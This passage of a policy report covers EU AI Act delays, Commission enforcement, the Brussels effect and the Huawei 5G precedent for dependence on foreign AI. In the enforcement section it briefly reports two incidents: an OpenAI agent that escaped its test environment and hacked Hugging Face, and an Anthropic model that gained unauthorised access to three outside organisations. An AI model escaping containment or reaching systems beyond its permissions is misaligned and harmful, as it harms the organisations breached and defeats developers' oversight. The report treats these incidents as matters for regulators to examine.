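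| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit checks | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The companies therefore got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses and none for frontier models. Some campaigners attribute the changes to lobbying. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces provisions of the wider package to companies' demands. By 2025, technology firms were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as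 EU considers easing digital rules*.

A match between a company's demand and a legal text doesn't show that one caused the other, and the delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Some postponement was likely even without the letter. The changes also disappointed some who wanted lighter rules. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, calls them "more cosmetic than real" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

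### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some of the leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined.

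OpenAI and Anthropic became the first real test. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but it reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

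*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies for more details. The Commission had not announced a fine or a recall. That is a slow start compared with the American export letter of June, but the Commission has to follow steps set out in law.

The act may also not cover the stage at which these incidents happened. Constantin reports that lawyers think the act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU has little control over a model that a developer keeps for its own use, even if that model breaks into a European company's systems.

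If the EU recalled a model, the developer would lose a market of about 450 million people, but European hospitals and businesses would also lose a model that no European company can match. A fine is a more believable threat because it would let them keep using the model.

### The Brussels effect

Europe might still influence AI elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the EU can set rules for the world without a treaty, which she calls the "Brussels effect". She developed the idea in a 2012 article and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The effect requires a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules that apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else.

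The last condition can be written as a comparison. Let D be the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe, and C the cost of following the European rules everywhere else too. A company that stays in Europe will apply the rules worldwide if

D > C

For example, the EU required a common charging port for phones, and in 2023 Apple put it on new iPhones worldwide because making a different phone for Europe would have cost more than it saved.

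AI satisfies some of these conditions. European users can't move out of the act's reach, and a developer doesn't want to train a frontier model twice. If it improves its security or publishes a summary of its training data for Europe, everyone benefits at almost no extra cost, so C is close to zero. But developers can easily treat Europe separately in many other ways, such as blocking a feature by location, giving Europeans a different filter or releasing a model there later. Meta withheld some open-weight models from European companies in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. For these choices D is small, and the effect mostly disappears.

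The regulator's capacity is also in doubt. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while each leading developer employs thousands of people. Uuk reports that organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November to complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

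Some evidence points to European influence abroad. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European rules, which suggests that the company would like to follow a single standard. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also has special duties for high-impact uses. But the leading developers already had safety plans, so the European act's effect on those plans may be small. The Commission doesn't seem content to rely on the European market for influence. It is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but has so far failed to persuade President Trump.

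### Huawei and the 5G networks

Governments faced an earlier choice between foreign suppliers when countries began building 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Huawei, a Chinese company, was then the largest maker of mobile network equipment, and American officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy or to disrupt networks. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the equipment. The US government also pressed its allies to exclude it, and warned that it might share less intelligence with countries that did not. Huawei denied that it would spy for China.

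In January 2020 the British government rejected this advice. It barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the network but let it supply up to 35% of the rest. In May the United States restricted foreign factories' use of American technology to make chips for Huawei. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

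Ministers expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. They later gave operators until the end of 2023, 11 months longer than planned, to remove Huawei from the core of their networks. Germany, whose operators relied heavily on Huawei, waited until 2024 to agree on deadlines and gave operators until 2029 for part of the work. In the United States, small carriers' approved costs for replacing Chinese equipment came to about $5 billion. Congress at first provided $1.9 billion and added about $3 billion in December 2024.

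Trump took credit for Britain's change of course, and the timing partly supports his claim. Diplomatic pressure had failed in January, but the chip rule changed what Britain could safely buy. Anger over Hong Kong and a revolt among Conservative MPs also pushed ministers towards a ban, so the chip rule was probably not the only cause. The operators could not prevent the ban, but they got seven years to comply, and all of them could buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead.

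### Countries that depend on another state's suppliers

The Huawei case suggests that a country can depend on a foreign government even when it buys from a company based in a third country. Britain's supplier, Huawei, was Chinese, but the United States controlled technology that Huawei needed. A government could be in the same position if it runs Chinese AI on American chips or a European model on an American cloud.

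Replacing an AI model is much easier than replacing mobile network equipment. A mobile operator has to send engineers to thousands of masts, whereas a bank can often move to another model in weeks, once it has tested the replacement. But Britain could replace Chinese equipment with products from Ericsson, which is Swedish, or Nokia, which is Finnish, without depending on a single powerful state. Most of the best AI models are American, so a country that replaces one American model with another still depends on the US government's permission.

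Britain also chose its own deadline for removing Huawei, whereas the countries cut off from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 had no warning. Most users there could switch to other models, so the 18-day cutoff did limited damage. A longer order covering every American developer would be far more serious, and an ally would have few ways to resist it beyond diplomacy.

One precaution is to keep an open-weight model on local machines. The Cairo Review expects the June order to make Chinese open models more attractive, because Washington can't switch them off. Users would then depend partly on Beijing, which could restrict future releases. Washington may also press its allies to avoid Chinese models. In October 2026 the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions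 on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The US campaign against Huawei also included a ban on federal purchases, but there is no evidence yet that Washington will ask its allies to adopt the AI ban.

The EU is trying to build its own alternatives. In October 2025 Virkkunen announced competitions to develop European frontier models (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). She also proposed that public bodies should prefer European AI, according to Open Future's *The European Commission presents the “Apply AI” Strategy* (2025). Such a model could be useful without being the best in the world. For example, the June order would not have affected a hospital that ran a slightly older European model on its own machines.
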